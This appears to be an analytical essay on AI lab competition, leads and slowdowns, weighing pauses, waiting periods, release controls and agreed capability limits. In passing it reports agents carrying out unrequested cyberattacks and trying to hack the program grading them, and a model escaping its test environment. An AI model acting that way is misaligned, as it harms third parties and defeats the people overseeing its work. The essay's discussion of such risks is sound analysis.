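A reasonable bar would be a pace at least 1.4 times that of the nearest rival, averaged over 18 months and higher at the end than at the start. If the two labs started level, the leader would then be about seven months ahead, a longer lead than any since GPT-4's. A shorter test would not be convincing, because METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 even with a year of data and unusual access. Nobody could therefore reliably tell a ratio of 1.2 from one of 1.4 after six months. The comparison would also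 have to exclude deliberate pauses, such as Anthropic's delay of its next training run.

Outsiders would need to give both labs' models the same tests and date each model from when most of its lab's staff could use it. Anthropic says it will bring in evaluators from several organisations to track its measures. OpenAI has published how long its agents run and how much they cost, but no estimate of how much faster its models are improving as a result.

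## What a lead would change, and who could cut it short

A lab that is seven months ahead of its nearest rival can pause for three months over safety worries and still be in front, while a lab that is level with its rivals would fall behind. A long lead could therefore make AI development safer, but it would also leave many important decisions to one company's judgement.

### If the labs stay level

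In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Ilya Sutskever, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, because competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone. In a close race, a rule that slows this research has to bind many developers. If it bound only the two leading labs, others would soon pass them, since even open-weight developers have usually caught up in four to nine months.

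In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley explains why a worried lab might keep going. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful lab reaches superintelligence first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If only the careful lab stops, the chance is 60%. If it continues and has a 50% chance of being first, the chance is 70%.

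But the careful lab's presence may also make everyone else hurry. If this lowers both figures by more than 10 points, stopping becomes the better choice. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but he thinks a leader has more power to pull other companies towards safe practices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can also set an example from second place, as Amodei admits.

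Labs that keep pace with each other by using the same training recipe may also share its flaws. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. We would expect this if the flaw came from the recipe, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, and labs buy many of the same training environments.

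Shared flaws reduce the protection that comes from having several labs. Suppose five labs each have a 5% chance that their best system goes badly wrong. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, but the other systems will probably still work and can help contain the damage. If all five have the same flaw, the chance of a failure is only 5%, but all the systems fail together.

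The best argument for a close race is that no single company can decide for everyone else. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman published on November 30, 2026, says competition helps prevent a concentration of power. If one company misuses or loses control of its AI, others can resist with systems of similar strength. That is an equally good reason to want several strong labs and to want them to build different systems.

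### If one lab pulls away

A lab with a very long lead might gain a decisive strategic advantage. A few executives, or a government that controlled them, could then make choices that nobody else could reverse. One serious mistake might also cause a catastrophe, because no other lab would have a system that could contain the leader's.

The best argument for a race with a clear leader is that the leader has time to test a dangerous system, find out what is wrong and retrain it before anyone else has built one. It can also publish its safety methods for followers to use when they reach the same level. For this to work, a lab that got ahead by pushing capabilities has to recognise the right moment to stop and give up revenue to do so, and any lab can convince itself that it is careful enough to do this.

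A lab's lead also has to be long enough. In September Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But by his account, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lab that stopped alone for even one year would therefore probably lose its lead before the year was over.

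Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary and probably requires an agreement with China. His group, the AI Futures Project, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If either Amodei or Lifland is roughly right about the time needed, the safety argument for a runaway leader holds only if its lead is much longer than any lab has had since GPT-4.

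### What Anthropic's delay bought

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing the frontier to safety projects such as alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

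Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Lifland reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the AI Futures Project's model. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Six weeks is the delay to one training run, while 2 to 3 days is the delay to the date when AI becomes dangerous. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers and existing models continue to improve algorithms and data, so the January run will use better methods than a November run would have. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up an "algorithmic overhang". The chips meant for the run can also do other work, such as reinforcement learning on models that Anthropic has already pretrained. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had planned to do this anyway.

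What Anthropic mainly loses is the help that the new model would have given its researchers for six weeks. In a much simpler calculation than the AI Futures Project's, if research would go s times as fast with the new model as with the current one, 42 days without it cost

42 × (1 − 1/s) days

of research at the faster pace. If the new model makes research 7% faster, the loss is just under 3 days. If it doubles the pace, the loss is 21 days. The low estimate is therefore plausible if the next model is a modest improvement, but it could be far too low if the model is a big jump, as Mythos may have been.

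The 14-day wait could matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. The table gives estimates of how much such waits would delay three milestones if developers kept to them throughout takeoff. The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's, and the last is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
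|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays add up because each model helps build the next. They are still fairly short, since research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027, an assumption he calls generous.

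Amodei is right that a six-week delay has a real commercial cost. Anthropic's best public model was level with OpenAI's in late November, so releasing its successor late could lose Anthropic customers. But if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it also sets Anthropic's research back by only a few days. The delay is therefore weak evidence about whether a lab would give up a large part of a real lead.

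The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the company to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, whose driver offers to slow to 85. This is a fair criticism of the wait, but Anthropic's other measures could still matter, because 100 more people will work on safety and the company has six more weeks to improve security before there is a stronger model to steal.

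OpenAI has slowed down too. In August 2026 it paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). But OpenAI was still level with Anthropic in late November, so a short pause doesn't seem to have made it fall behind.

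### Government control over releases

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

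For 19 days, the withdrawal removed whatever public lead those models had given Anthropic. It probably affected the company's research lead much less. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* used METR's chart to compare the models available to Anthropic's staff with those available to the public. From late February to late September 2026, the staff's models averaged about 5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index, or about two months of progress at the recent rate. The average is 5.4 points when the time after the public lost access to Claude Fable is included.

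Controls on release can even protect the leader's research lead. While the government reviews or blocks a model, rivals can't rent it for their own research or train their own models on its outputs. If the leader's staff can still use it, the leader gets a longer head start but loses sales. A 30-day review that applied to every lab would mostly preserve the order of public releases.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel proposes a rule with the opposite effect, that no lab may use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for 90 days. Brinton would likewise let labs use only publicly released models for their own research. Either rule would shorten leads by ending the leader's exclusive use of its best model. But some models may be too dangerous to release. Under either rule, Anthropic's current pause on general releases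 would also stop it from using its new models for research, which would give it a strong incentive to release them too early.

Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on all American frontier labs, which would be more neutral between them. If every lab waits equally long after each model, the time lag between them might not change, but the capability gap would shrink because they would all be improving more slowly. Chinese developers would gain on all the American labs unless China adopted a similar rule.

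### Agreed limits

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman propose that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before each step up. OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, which Anthropic considers too easy to game.

Any limit that worked would shorten a lead, because the leader would reach it first and have to wait. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and takes six months to show that its safeguards are good enough for the next step. Its rival reaches the limit two months before the leader can move on. If the two labs share their safety research, they may continue together. Otherwise, the one with the better safeguards goes first, and its lead in safety becomes a lead in capability. That would give labs a valuable incentive to improve their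 safeguards, provided that they couldn't pass the test with misleading evidence.

Hidden algorithms could undo this effect, as Larsen and colleagues warned. Labs may also be unable to make such agreements by themselves, since some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, as Amodei notes. OpenAI's plan is so far only a proposal, and according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), there was still no formal agreement to slow down in August.

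### Chips, mergers and fear

Export controls on chips protect the American lead over China but do little to change the order among American labs. Amodei wants to keep them and, according to Mowshowitz, supports three bills to restrain China further. The earlier formula for compute and time implies that halving Chinese labs' compute relative to their American rivals' would add less than four months to their lag, if methods kept spreading as before. That would help but is much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. A stolen model could cancel the gain immediately, so better security also protects a lead.

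The effect of a merger depends on who merges. Two followers that pooled their chips and methods could catch up sooner, while a leader that bought its closest rival would remove the company most likely to end its lead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised something like a voluntary merger. It would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and would help that project instead. No lab has yet done this. Siegler points out that Microsoft and Amazon have large investments in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that their chief executives say they are comfortable with others leading. Investors who profit whichever of the two wins have less reason to fund a serious challenger, which protects both leaders.

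Fear can shorten a lead by making rivals work harder or by provoking sabotage. A rumour that others had solved two famous problems led OpenAI to put thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that a country that saw a rival about to dominate through AI would try to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. If this is right, a lead becomes less secure as it grows, at least once other governments notice it.

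A leader might reduce that fear by letting outsiders see what it is doing. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who are meant to have roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei wants the law to require its competitors to do the same. These evaluators could tell the American government whether a lab was keeping its promises. Persuading China would be harder, because its government would need a reason to trust inspectors who work inside American companies.
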